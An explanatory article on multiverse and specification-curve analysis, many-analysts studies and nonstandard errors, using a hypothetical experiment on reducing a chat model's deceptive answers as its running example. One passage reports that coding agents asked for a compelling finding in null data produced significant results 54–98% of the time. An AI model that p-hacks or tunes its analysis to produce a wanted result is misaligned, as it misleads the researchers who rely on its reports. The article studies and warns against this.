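# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis when every analytic choice can be run

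## Why one dataset can support many conclusions

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible version of an analysis on the same data and report all of the results. Researchers more commonly report one version or a handful. A specification curve plots the estimates from such an analysis in order of size and shows the decisions behind each one underneath. The method developed mainly in economics and psychology, where competent researchers repeatedly reached different answers to the same question using the same data. Before running a test, researchers have to decide what to count, what to leave out and what to compare, and those decisions can change the result.

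### One experiment, 32 analyses

In a hypothetical experiment, a lab has changed how it trains a chat model and wants to know whether the change reduces deceptive answers. It asks the old model 1,000 questions and the new model another 1,000 from the same pool. Every question gives the model some reason to mislead the user. The old model gives 300 deceptive answers, 650 honest ones and 50 refusals. The new model gives 250 deceptive answers, 400 honest ones and 350 refusals.

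Whether deception fell after training depends on how the lab treats refusals. If the lab counts them as non-deceptive answers, the deception rate fell from 30% to 25%, and a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01. If the lab drops them, on the ground that a refusal is no evidence about a model's honesty, the rate rose from 32% (300 of 950) to 38% (250 of 650), with a p-value of about 0.004. The same 2,000 answers therefore support both "the training works" and "the training backfires", each with a statistically significant result. The two versions arguably have different estimands (an estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate), since the first measures how often users get misled and the second measures how often the model misleads when it does answer. That difference matters for deciding which versions belong together, but a paper that reported only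 one of them would still look normal.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. An analyst who chooses a single test before seeing the data will therefore get a significant result about one time in twenty when there is no real effect.

How to handle refusals is an *analytic choice*, a point in a study where a researcher could defend two or more options (many authors call it a fork). The experiment has at least four other analytic choices.

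| Analytic choice | One option | Another option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who scores the answers | A second AI model | Human raters |
| Half-truths | Count as deceptive | Count as honest |
| Refusals | Count as not deceptive | Drop |
| Ambiguous questions | Keep | Drop |
| Comparison | Raw difference in rates | Difference adjusted for topic |

A *specification* is one complete analysis, with one option selected for every choice. Five choices with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 specifications. The *grid* is the set of specifications that a researcher actually runs.

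Suppose the training change had no effect. Each specification then has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result. If the 32 tests were independent, the chance of all of them being non-significant would be 0.95³², or about 19%. *P-hacking*, which means trying one specification after another until one is significant and reporting only that one, would therefore produce a false positive about 81% of the time.

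The 81% is too high for any real study, because its specifications overlap. Two that differ only in whether they include a dozen ambiguous questions will use nearly the same answers and give nearly the same p-value, so the second adds little to the chance of a false alarm. If all 32 specifications were identical, the false-alarm rate would be 5%, the same as for a single analysis. The true rate lies between 5% and 81%, depending on how much each choice changes the data.

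The best-known attempt to quantify this is *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which simulated 15,000 experiments with no true effect. A researcher who has two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5, and tests each one and then their average gets a false positive 9.5% of the time. That is less than the 14.3% expected from three independent tests, because the measures are correlated, but still nearly twice the nominal 5%. The simulations covered three other common choices: adding more participants when the first test fails (7.7% on its own), controlling for gender or not (11.7%), and dropping one of three experimental conditions or not (12.6%). Adding up what each choice contributes above the nominal 5% would predict a combined rate of about 27%. The simulated rate with all four was 60.7%, about what 18 independent tests would produce, because every option for one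 choice can be combined with every option for the others.

Simmons and colleagues also took these liberties in an experiment with real participants. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, and reported that the Beatles song made its listeners nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

The number of possible analyses grows quickly with the number of choices. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* gives an example in which five choices with five options each produce 3,125 analyses. Twenty choices with two options each produce 1,048,576, and twenty is not many for an experiment that involves prompts, samples, judges, filters and a statistical model.

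### Why a single test can be enough

The term "p-hacking" suggests hunting for a result, which most researchers know they did not do. In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman and his co-author Eric Loken argued that such researchers' p-values can still be misleading. They write *y* for the data, φ for the full set of analytic choices and T for the test. A researcher who settles φ in advance computes T(*y*; φ), and the p-value is valid. A researcher who goes fishing computes T(*y*; φ) for many different φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think researchers usually compute T(*y*; φ(*y*)), which means they run only one test but choose it partly on the basis of the data.

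This matters even when the researcher runs only one test, because a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other datasets. It is the probability that the whole procedure would give a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. In the deception experiment, suppose half of the questions are about money and half about health. The researcher sees a clear change in the answers to the money questions and little change on the health questions, remembers that the new training examples were mostly about money, and tests only the money questions. Had the change appeared on the health questions, there would have been a sensible reason to test those instead. If the training does nothing, the chance that the more striking half comes out significant is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, which is nearly double the nominal 5% rate even though the researcher ran only one test.

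In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman (2018) responds to the standard defence, "I only did one comparison", by arguing that the multiple-comparisons problem is still there if the data the researcher saw affected the analysis. He sees little difference between choices about processing the data and choices about modelling them, since both create forks in the analysis.

Gelman and Loken illustrate this with two studies, published in the same psychology journal in 2013, of how the menstrual cycle affects behaviour. One compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, excluding the rest, and reported that ovulation shifted politics and religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Each team had a respectable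 reason for its choice of days, and each found a significant result with the comparison it chose. When critics raised the issue, the first team replied that it had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe this, but they argue that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that with different data "red or pink" would have become "pink" without anyone feeling they had made a decision.

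A researcher can also accept that different data would have led to a different analysis and see no problem with it, since a paper should report what turned up. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for that position, but a researcher who takes it can no longer claim that a result this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and so has to drop the p-value.

The choice of analysis matters most when measurements are noisy and the effect is small, such as a difference of a few percentage points. If a training change cut deceptive answers from 60% to 5%, almost any rule for scoring half-truths would show the drop.

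### Two remedies

*Preregistration* means recording the hypotheses and the analysis plan, with a date, before collecting or seeing the data. In the notation above, it fixes φ before *y* exists, so the result cannot influence the method. The plan need not cover every decision, as *Preregistration* explains, provided that readers can tell the planned parts from the rest. A preregistered p-value can keep its standard interpretation, but it still comes from one specification, and readers don't see the results of the other 31. A lab that had preregistered "drop refusals" would honestly report that its training backfired, while a lab that had preregistered "count refusals as not deceptive" would just as honestly report success. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) argue in *Specification Curve* that when valid analyses disagree, researchers who commit to one of them in a conventional plan also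 commit blindly to its conclusion.

*Multiverse analysis* instead reports the whole grid. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers across disciplines, defines it as testing a single hypothesis across all the data-processing and statistical pipelines that one could justify. A reader of the deception study would get 32 estimates rather than one, and might notice that the sign of the effect depends almost entirely on the refusal rule. People can then debate directly whether a refusal is an honest answer. A weakness of the method is that somebody still has to decide which specifications are *defensible*, meaning that they address the question asked, are statistically valid and do not merely repeat one another. Researchers can also combine the two remedies by preregistering the grid itself.

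### Where the method came from

Complaints about selective reporting predate the present forms of multiverse and specification-curve analysis. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), the economist Edward Leamer described colleagues who fit perhaps thousands of models and publish the one or two that please them. His slogan, "The mapping is the message," meant that researchers should report how their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

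Leamer's example was the death penalty. A regression on 1950 murder rates in 44 American states, with all the candidate variables included, implied that each execution deterred 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined researchers who disagreed about which variables the model needed. For a "right winger", who insists only on including the variables that measure punishment, the estimates ranged from about 1 to 23 murders prevented per execution. For a "bleeding heart", who insists only on including the economic variables, they ranged from 26 murders prevented to 12 caused per execution. He concluded that nobody should believe an inference that minor changes in assumptions can reverse.

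Economists followed the advice moderately. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, a later review of the field, describes this kind of sensitivity analysis as helpful but not revolutionary, and attributes the larger improvement to better research designs, such as real and natural experiments.

Psychologists returned to the idea after their field had trouble replicating its findings. In 2016 Gelman and three researchers at KU Leuven named the method "multiverse analysis" and tried it on the study of ovulation, politics and religiosity. For the first of the study's two samples, they found 120 reasonable ways to process the data, taking the options where possible from the original team's other publications. The published effect on religiosity was significant in 7 of the 120.

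Simonsohn and colleagues had by then circulated their own version, in 2015, which they published in final form in 2020. They contributed the specification curve and a *joint test*, which tests whether the curve as a whole differs significantly from what it would look like if there were no effect. Their method varies every decision about how to turn a hypothesis into a number, whereas earlier methods in Leamer's tradition had mostly varied the control variables. One of their test cases was a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The journal had published four critical letters, which together raised three different objections to the analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues combined five kinds of decision into 1,728 reasonable specifications, and 37 of these supported the finding at the usual significance threshold.

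Researchers in other fields had meanwhile developed similar procedures under names such as "vibration of effects" and "multimodel analysis". Short and colleagues propose "multiverse analysis" as the common term.

### What changes when analysis is cheap

Computing power was seldom the obstacle to running every combination of analytic choices. In *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, Poldrack fitted 48 models of the relation between bill length and bill depth in 333 penguins, which took about one second on a laptop. Longer bills were deeper in most of the models but shallower in a subset that ignored species. The slow part is the human work of finding the choices, writing code that works for every combination, and sorting out the models that fail to run.

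AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own, now do much of that work. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had each agent fit 100 candidate specifications and choose one to report. An agent's analysis took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that speed and cost, lack of time is no longer a good reason not to run the full grid. Software can also log every step, including analyses that a human analyst would try and forget.

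But choosing among analyses also takes little effort. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of the reports contained a significant result. An agent that revises its analysis after looking at the data invalidates the p-value even if, like Gelman and Loken's researchers, it never deliberately searches for a significant result. Miao and colleagues warn that the finished report may not reveal the problem, since each step can be standard and the code can reproduce the results perfectly.

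P-hacking and multiverse analysis both involve analysing the same data many times. Spector points out in *Multiverse Analysis Can Increase Research Integrity* that they differ in whether the researcher reports every analysis or only the ones that worked. Agents have made both easy, and it is unclear whether researchers will use them to publish every specification or to find the one they wanted, and how a reader could tell which they had done.

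## What happened when many research teams analysed the same data

Before AI agents could run an analysis for a few dollars, several groups of scientists had measured how much human analysts' results differ. In a *many-analysts study*, the organisers give independent teams the same data and hypothesis and compare their results. The teams typically become co-authors of the final paper whatever they find, so they have little reason to p-hack, and any spread in their results should come mainly from honest judgements and mistakes.

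### Red cards, brain scans and immigration

In the first of these studies, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and included the number of red cards each player had received from each referee during his career. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

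Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect. The median estimate was an odds ratio of 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, but that range overstates the disagreement because the two highest estimates were extremely imprecise (the top one had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66). Fifteen of the 29 estimates lie between 1.21 and 1.39. Significance was a poor guide to the size of the effect. One team's odds ratio of 1.03 was significant, while the estimate of 2.93 was not.

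The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Late in the project, one team leader noticed that controlling for a player's club and league might explain some of the non-significant results. The dataset listed only each player's current club and league, although many players had received their red cards elsewhere. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep. The published spread therefore remained even after the teams had reviewed one another's methods and discussed this flaw.

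Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, ran a similar exercise with brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Seventy teams, all but one of which had published this kind of research, gave yes-or-no verdicts on nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region. No two teams processed the scans the same way. They largely agreed on four hypotheses, with 84% saying yes to one and 6% saying yes to each of the other three. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

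The teams' intermediate results were more alike than their conclusions. Each team first mapped the strength of the evidence at every point in the brain, and within the main cluster of teams these maps correlated at 0.44 to 0.85 on average, depending on the hypothesis. When the organisers pooled the maps, they found evidence supporting four of the nine hypotheses, including three for which most teams had answered no. Counting significant results can therefore mislead even when analysts broadly agree about the data, because each team reduces the strength of the evidence to a yes or a no.

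The widest disagreement came from sociology and political science. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The data came from a survey run in 31 countries, in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, with six questions about whether government should provide things like pensions and health care. The organisers also supplied two measures of immigration, immigrants as a share of the population (the "stock") and the change in that share (the "flow").

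Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, about 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the stock and flow of immigrants, so there were 89 conclusions in all, of which 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 said the data could not test it. A reader of only one of these analyses could have concluded that immigration erodes support for the welfare state, that it strengthens it, or that the question can't be answered.

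### Nonstandard errors

In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) named this kind of disagreement and gave a way to measure it. A *nonstandard error* measures how much an estimate varies across analysts who have the same sample, whereas an ordinary *standard error* measures how much it would vary if the same analyst repeated the same analysis on new samples.

Team *j*'s estimate can be written as *X*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ + εⱼ, where *e*ⱼ is the value the team's method would give with unlimited data and εⱼ is sampling error. The standard error describes the spread of εⱼ. The nonstandard error is the interquartile range of the estimates *X*ⱼ, which is the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles. As the sample grows, εⱼ and the standard error shrink towards zero, but the nonstandard error approaches the interquartile range of the *e*ⱼ, because more data doesn't remove differences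 between the teams' methods.

Menkveld and colleagues measured spread with the interquartile range because a few extreme estimates would have greatly inflated the standard deviation. For example, one team estimated that market efficiency had increased by 74,491% a year.

The 164 teams analysed 720 million records of trades in a European stock-index future over 17 years. Each team estimated the yearly percentage change in six features of the market. Some features were abstract, such as market efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk), and others could be measured almost by counting, such as the share of trading volume from clients. The table compares the nonstandard error for each feature with the spread expected from sampling alone. The last column is the median standard error across teams multiplied by 1.35, the ratio of the interquartile range to the standard deviation in a normal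 distribution.

| Yearly change in | Median estimate (%) | Nonstandard error (points) | Spread from sampling alone (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Realised bid–ask spread (dealers' earnings per trade) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Realised bid–ask spread on clients' orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of clients' orders placed at the market price | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
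| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 |

Overall, the disagreement between teams was similar in size to the sampling uncertainty, although a conventional paper reports only the sampling uncertainty. The disagreement was about twice as large as the sampling uncertainty for market efficiency, but smaller for the two shares, which leave less room for interpretation. For each of the six hypotheses, however, some teams found a significant change in one direction and others found one in the opposite direction, according to *New publication*, an announcement from the Stockholm School of Economics, the home institution of two of the organisers.

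Researchers don't expect this much variation. Menkveld and colleagues paid the teams for accurate guesses about the spread of results, and most guessed too low. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues set up markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would report each brain finding as significant. The traders, including those who had analysed the scans themselves, overestimated the number.

### Expertise, beliefs and peer review

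There is little evidence that readers could avoid outlying results by trusting only the stronger analysts. Silberzahn and colleagues found that 78% of the nine teams with the most statistical training and teaching experience reported a significant effect, against 68% of the others, and the two groups' estimates were about equally scattered. In the immigration study, expertise in methods or in the topic predicted neither the estimates nor the conclusions. Menkveld and colleagues combined publications, seniority, experience and team size into a single score. Teams one standard deviation higher on this score were less likely to report an extreme estimate, but the interquartile range of their estimates was, if anything, slightly wider (by 2.8%).

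Prior belief did not explain much either. In the football study, the correlation between team leaders' initial beliefs and the effects they later reported was 0.14. With 29 teams, the confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. The correlation between their final beliefs and their reported effects was 0.43, which suggests that the analysts adjusted their beliefs to their results more than the reverse. Breznau and colleagues had more than twice as many teams and a more political question, and they also found no significant association between analysts' attitudes to immigration and their results.

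The studies conflict on whether peer ratings are related to teams' results. The football analysts rated one another's methods before seeing any results, and teams with high ratings got nearly the same median odds ratio (1.31) as teams with low ratings (1.28), with a similar scatter. In the finance study, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a nonstandard error a third smaller, and better reproducibility of the team's code was associated with a nonstandard error a quarter smaller. The finance study had far more data for detecting such a pattern, but its reviewers read each team's findings as well as its methods, so they may have given papers lower ratings because the estimates looked odd.

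The finance teams revised their work in stages, and by the end the nonstandard error had fallen by 47%. They first received written reviews, then saw the five highest-rated papers, and finally could submit any estimate they believed, without supporting code. Some of that convergence may be copying, which Gao and Xiao (2026) observed in *When AI Analysts Disagree* when they put AI agents through similar stages. In the immigration study, teams could also revise after seeing everyone's results, but none did.

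### How much the recorded choices explained

Breznau and colleagues went further than the others in trying to trace results back to decisions. They read the code for every model and listed 166 decisions, from the choice of estimator to the countries included. The list also counted team characteristics, such as software and prior beliefs. They tested whether the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made could predict the results. Features of the research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and characteristics of the researchers explained at most 1.2%, leaving 95.2% unexplained. Of the variance between teams, 82.4% was unexplained.

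The most quoted number in the literature is the 95.2% of variance in results that the teams' recorded decisions left unexplained. Each estimate follows mechanically from the data and the code, so all of that variance has a cause. A regression on a list of decisions mostly captures each decision's average effect, and it does badly when the effect of one depends on several others. The organisers tried adding interactions, but with so few teams they could fit only a handful. They also simulated 2,304 models, programming every choice themselves, and the decisions still explained only about 16% of the variance. The 95.2% is therefore good evidence that a checklist of an analyst's decisions won't predict the result, but much weaker evidence that something other than those decisions produced it.

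When the organisers looked for specific reasons why teams' results differed, they found some. In the finance study, teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find that market efficiency had declined, while some that compared days and months found that it had improved. Teams also calculated growth rates differently. If a quantity falls from 100 to 50 one day and returns to 100 the next, it has no trend, but its daily ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, an apparent growth rate of 25% a day. Teams that averaged daily ratios and scaled them up to a year could get very different results from teams that used logarithms, where the fall and the rise cancel out.

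Some of the spread came from errors. In the brain-imaging study, seven teams' maps for two hypotheses showed the opposite pattern from the main group's, and in at least four cases the team's model did not separate the response to potential gains from the response to the task in general. In the immigration study, the organisers could not reproduce some teams' findings because of coding mistakes, and those teams' results changed after correction. An independent agency scored the finance teams' code for reproducibility at an average of 64.5 out of 100, with most code reproducing either almost perfectly or hardly at all. The spread in a many-analysts study is therefore wider than the spread among defensible specifications, because it also includes results from indefensible ones.

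### Were the teams answering the same question?

The main objection to these studies is that the teams were often answering different questions, rather than disagreeing about how to answer the same one. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the football data and concluded that an unclear research question was the main reason the teams' results diverged. Once they defined precisely what they wanted to estimate and chose control variables to match, the results varied only within a narrow range.

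The football question can mean at least two things. One is whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, for whatever reason. Another is whether referees punish the same foul more harshly when the player has darker skin. Suppose, for illustration, that clubs more often use darker-skinned players in defence and that defenders foul more. An analyst asking the first question should not control for position, because position is part of the reason the totals differ, but an analyst asking the second should. Both can make no mistakes and still report different numbers, and averaging those numbers would answer neither question. In the actual study, 69% of the teams controlled for position.

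Auspurg and Brüderl quote two organisers of the football study, who warned in 2015 that "taking any single analysis seriously could be a mistake". But if the teams had different estimands, the study shows that researchers should state their questions more precisely, and it gives much less reason to distrust a paper whose question is precise.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, similarly argues that the immigration study tested several hypotheses rather than one. It used at least two measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy. A person might resent new arrivals competing for housing and still want the state to pay for pensions, so a negative result on one outcome and a null result on another would not contradict each other. Sixteen of the teams treated immigrant stock and flow as separate tests.

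In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that careful specification is important, but they argue that their design copied a situation social scientists often face, in which they have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. On this view, real analysts have to choose what to estimate, often without saying so, and a study that fixed that choice in advance would have missed an important source of variation.

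The study's own regressions are a second reason to doubt that the spread in results came simply from mixing different outcomes and immigration measures. If it had, knowing which survey question and which measure a model used would have predicted much of its result. Both were among the candidate predictors, and the design decisions together explained very little. This does not solve the problem with comparing teams' conclusions, though, because two teams can give opposite verdicts on "the hypothesis" while having different hypotheses in mind.

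The finance results suggest that vagueness explains much of the spread but not all of it. The nonstandard error was 6.7 percentage points for market efficiency, which each team had to define for itself, and 1.2 points for the clients' share of volume, which the data recorded almost directly. But 1.2 points is still large for a simple proportion with a median trend of −3.3% a year.

Standardising parts of the brain-imaging analysis did not produce agreement either. About half of the teams used scans that the organisers had cleaned with a standard procedure, and using these scans made no significant difference to how often teams reported an effect. When the organisers applied one significance threshold and one definition of each brain region to every team's map, the conclusions varied about as much as before. The differences must have arisen earlier, in how the teams modelled the scans.

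Naming the estimand does not always eliminate the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts the football data and a prescribed estimand, and their answers still varied widely. However, the estimand was an "adjusted" difference in risk, which leaves open what to adjust for.

### A random sample of published papers

Another limitation of all four studies is that the organisers picked the topic. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, acknowledge that earlier projects could be accused of deliberately choosing areas with little consensus. They drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, took one claim from each, and had at least five people independently reanalyse the original data. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

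Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original paper to within 0.05 standard deviations. This tolerance is strict, because a defensible change to the exclusion rules can easily move an estimate by more. With a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations, the figure was 57%. More of the reanalyses, 74%, reached the same conclusion as the original, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect.

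So when a reanalysis disagreed with a published claim, it usually failed to find the effect and seldom found the opposite one. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, because if authors report their most favourable specification, other analysts will get weaker results on average. Real effects close to the significance threshold would also produce it, and the percentages alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

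These figures are a better starting point than the immigration study for judging an ordinary paper. But they still come from the social and behavioural sciences, where much of the data is observational and concepts such as "support" or "well-being" can be measured in many ways. Breznau and colleagues point out that experiments often involve fewer decisions, and that their own study might overstate the variability in the natural sciences. They also note that processing brain scans or telescope images is more complicated than anything they asked their teams to do.

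### Reading a paper that reports one analysis

A published confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of analyst. As a rough guide to the difference this makes, suppose the two sources of uncertainty are independent and normally distributed. If they are equally large, as they were for the realised spread on clients' orders in the finance study, an interval that covered both would be about 1.4 times as wide as the published one. For market efficiency, it would be about 2.2 times as wide. The right multiplier depends on the question and the data, so nobody can look it up for a new paper, but using the published interval unchanged means assuming that every competent analyst would have made the same choices.

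The paper's finding may still be true. Of the 29 teams that analysed the football data, 20 found a significant effect, and most of the other nine had positive estimates that were smaller or less precise. A team picked at random would therefore have had a 69% chance of publishing a significant result. Two papers that disagree about significance may disagree about very little, and readers can check whether they conflict by comparing their estimates and estimands. The direction of a published effect is generally more reliable than its size, and both are more reliable than a p-value just under 0.05.

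A surprising result isn't evidence of p-hacking either, because the teams in these studies had nothing to gain from significance and their results still varied. An author's reputation offers little reassurance, since seniority and publications did not reliably reduce the variation. Code that reproduces the reported numbers is a somewhat better sign, as is a hypothesis specific enough that two researchers working independently would measure it the same way.

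Silberzahn and colleagues point out that preregistration would not have removed the variation between the teams analysing the football data, since each team could have registered a different defensible plan. The immigration study came close to testing this, because its teams had to submit an analysis plan before running their models. They still produced both significantly positive and significantly negative estimates.

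## Deciding which specifications belong in the analysis

Some of the disagreement in the many-analysts studies came from mistakes, and some from teams answering different questions. A single researcher running a multiverse analysis can produce both kinds of disagreement on a larger scale, because software will combine any options it is given. The researcher therefore has to decide which specifications to include, and most disputes about published multiverse analyses concern that decision.

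### From a question to a grid

The steps below largely follow the guide by Short and colleagues.

1. Fix the estimand, in enough detail that another researcher could tell whether a given analysis estimates it.
2. List the analytic choices, from measuring the variables to fitting the model.
3. List the options for each choice. Researchers usually take these from a systematic review of earlier studies, from a panel of experts, or from independent teams who each submit the analysis they would prefer.
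4. Remove the indefensible options and write down why.
5. Combine the remaining options and remove any combinations that don't work together, again with reasons.
6. If the grid is still too large to run, run a random sample of it.

Fixing the estimand can shrink the grid. In the deception experiment, the two refusal rules answer different questions, so choosing one question also fixes the rule and cuts the grid from 32 specifications to 16. A lab interested in both questions needs two grids of 16. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains that if specifications have different estimands, differences between their results may reflect the change of estimand rather than uncertainty about how to analyse the data.

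Two options can each be reasonable alone but unsuitable in combination. Short and colleagues give the example of an aggressive rule for removing outliers, which may leave too little data for a complex model if the sample is small. The order of operations can matter too, since removing extreme incomes before taking logarithms may exclude different people than removing them afterwards.

Analysts discover that some specifications are indefensible only after running them. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, reanalysed a study of whether German politicians from left-leaning and right-leaning parties express different personality traits. One of the language models they used to label the politicians' sentences failed on more than half of the sentences. The models' failures were also spread unevenly across the parties, which could bias the comparison. Linde and colleagues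 reported these failures instead of quietly dropping the specifications. Short and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard for data quality or reliability and excluding whatever falls below it. They warn against using effect size to choose between specifications, because measurement bias can make an effect larger.

When a grid is too large to run in full, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random subset of a few thousand specifications. A random sample of 2,000 would estimate the share of specifications with a positive result to within about two percentage points, but it could easily miss the most extreme results. Linde and colleagues prefer to run a small set of the most important specifications, and they want researchers to preregister that set because deciding what counts as important is also an analytic choice.

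### Three conditions for a specification

Simonsohn and colleagues set three conditions for a defensible specification: relevance to the question, statistical validity and no redundancy. In the deception experiment, an analysis that counted factual errors would fail the relevance condition, because a model can be wrong without misleading anyone on purpose.

An analysis would be statistically invalid if the lab asked each of its 1,000 questions ten times and treated the 10,000 answers as independent. If the model answered each question the same way every time, the nine repeats would add no information, but the calculated standard error would still shrink by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10). The lab would then find significant differences far too often.

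Simonsohn and colleagues illustrate redundancy with two ways of taking the logarithm of a variable that is sometimes zero, log(*x* + 1) and log(*x* + 1.1), which give nearly the same results. Redundant options do harm even when each is sound, because they give what is effectively one option extra weight in any summary of the grid. If a choice has two real options and the researcher adds nine near-copies of one of them, that option and its copies will fill 91% of the grid instead of half.

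Applying these conditions takes a lot of judgement. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson explain each decision behind their grid for the hurricane study in a supplement to the 2020 version of their paper, *Specification curve analysis*. The original researchers had dropped the two deadliest storms and modelled deaths with a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts. Simonsohn and colleagues added linear regression on the logarithm of deaths. Other statisticians had discouraged taking logarithms of counts, but they had based their advice on simulated data that suited the count models, and a well-cited study of disaster deaths had used the logarithm.

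They rejected a "zero-inflated" model, which would have needed variables that predict whether a storm kills anyone but not how many people it kills. Only 10% of the storms had killed nobody, so they judged the complication not worth it. They also left out tropical storms and hurricanes elsewhere in the world. They considered adding them a sensible robustness check, but an unusual one, because most researchers can't expand their data so easily.

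The decision to combine two kinds of effect in the hurricane grid is harder to defend. Some specifications estimate whether feminine names increase deaths overall, and others estimate whether the effect of a feminine name grows with the storm's severity. Simonsohn and colleagues put both on the same scale by converting them into a predicted number of extra deaths, but a researcher could reasonably treat them as separate questions.

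### Equivalent, better and uncertain options

An analysis can be acceptable and still be worse than an alternative. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) therefore ask researchers to compare the options for each choice before combining them. They distinguish three types of choice.

| Type of choice | What the researcher knows | What to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
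| E (equivalence) | The options should work about equally well | Put them all in one grid | Excluding values more than 2.5 or more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean |
| N (non-equivalence) | One option is better | Use the better one, and analyse any others separately | Using a full questionnaire or one item from it |
| U (uncertainty) | Nobody knows which option is better, or whether they are equivalent | Run separate grids and treat the results as exploratory | Using a questionnaire or an observation of behaviour |

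Equally justified options can both belong in the analysis if they could produce different results. Two outlier cut-offs, for example, may exclude different people, so running both shows whether the result depends on an arbitrary decision. Running both log(*x* + 1) and log(*x* + 1.1) adds almost no information because their results are unlikely to differ much.

Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three common ways that options can differ in more than arbitrary detail. One is how accurately they measure the concept. In a study of teenagers' well-being and digital technology, Orben and Przybylski measured well-being with thousands of combinations of questionnaire items, including single items. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one full 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores is signal rather than noise, while a single item has a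 reliability of about 0.14. Because the observed correlation is proportional to the square root of reliability, a single item should show a correlation only about 40% as large as the full questionnaire does, even if technology affects well-being equally in both analyses.

Options can also differ in precision. In a study of social class and generosity, different exclusion rules left between 114 and 300 participants. All else being equal, a confidence interval from the smallest sample would be about 1.6 times as wide as one from the largest, so an effect could lose significance just because the analyst discarded data. Finally, the options may estimate different effects, which happens most often when researchers vary the control variables.

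Short and colleagues treat comparing the options as optional, depending on the purpose of the analysis. If researchers want to know why published studies of an effect disagree, they should include the methods those studies used, even the poor ones. If they want to know how large the effect is, the poor methods will only obscure the answer. Short and colleagues also report disagreement about the word "equivalence", since any two methods that process the data differently will give at least slightly different results. Some researchers would prefer a sliding scale to three types.

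### Adjusting for a variable that the treatment changes

In another version of the deception experiment, each model answers all 1,000 questions it is asked, but the new training makes the model add caveats such as "I can't verify this".

| | Old model: deceptive answers | New model: deceptive answers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a caveat | 20 of 200 (10%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | −2 points |
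| Answers without a caveat | 280 of 800 (35%) | 66 of 200 (33%) | −2 points |
| All answers | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | −17 points |

The training reduced deception by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 13 to 21). An analyst might propose adjusting for caveats to compare like with like, but a linear regression that does so gives a reduction of only 2 points, which is not significant (p is about 0.36). The adjustment removes most of the effect because the training worked mainly by moving answers from the group with a high deception rate to the group with a low one.

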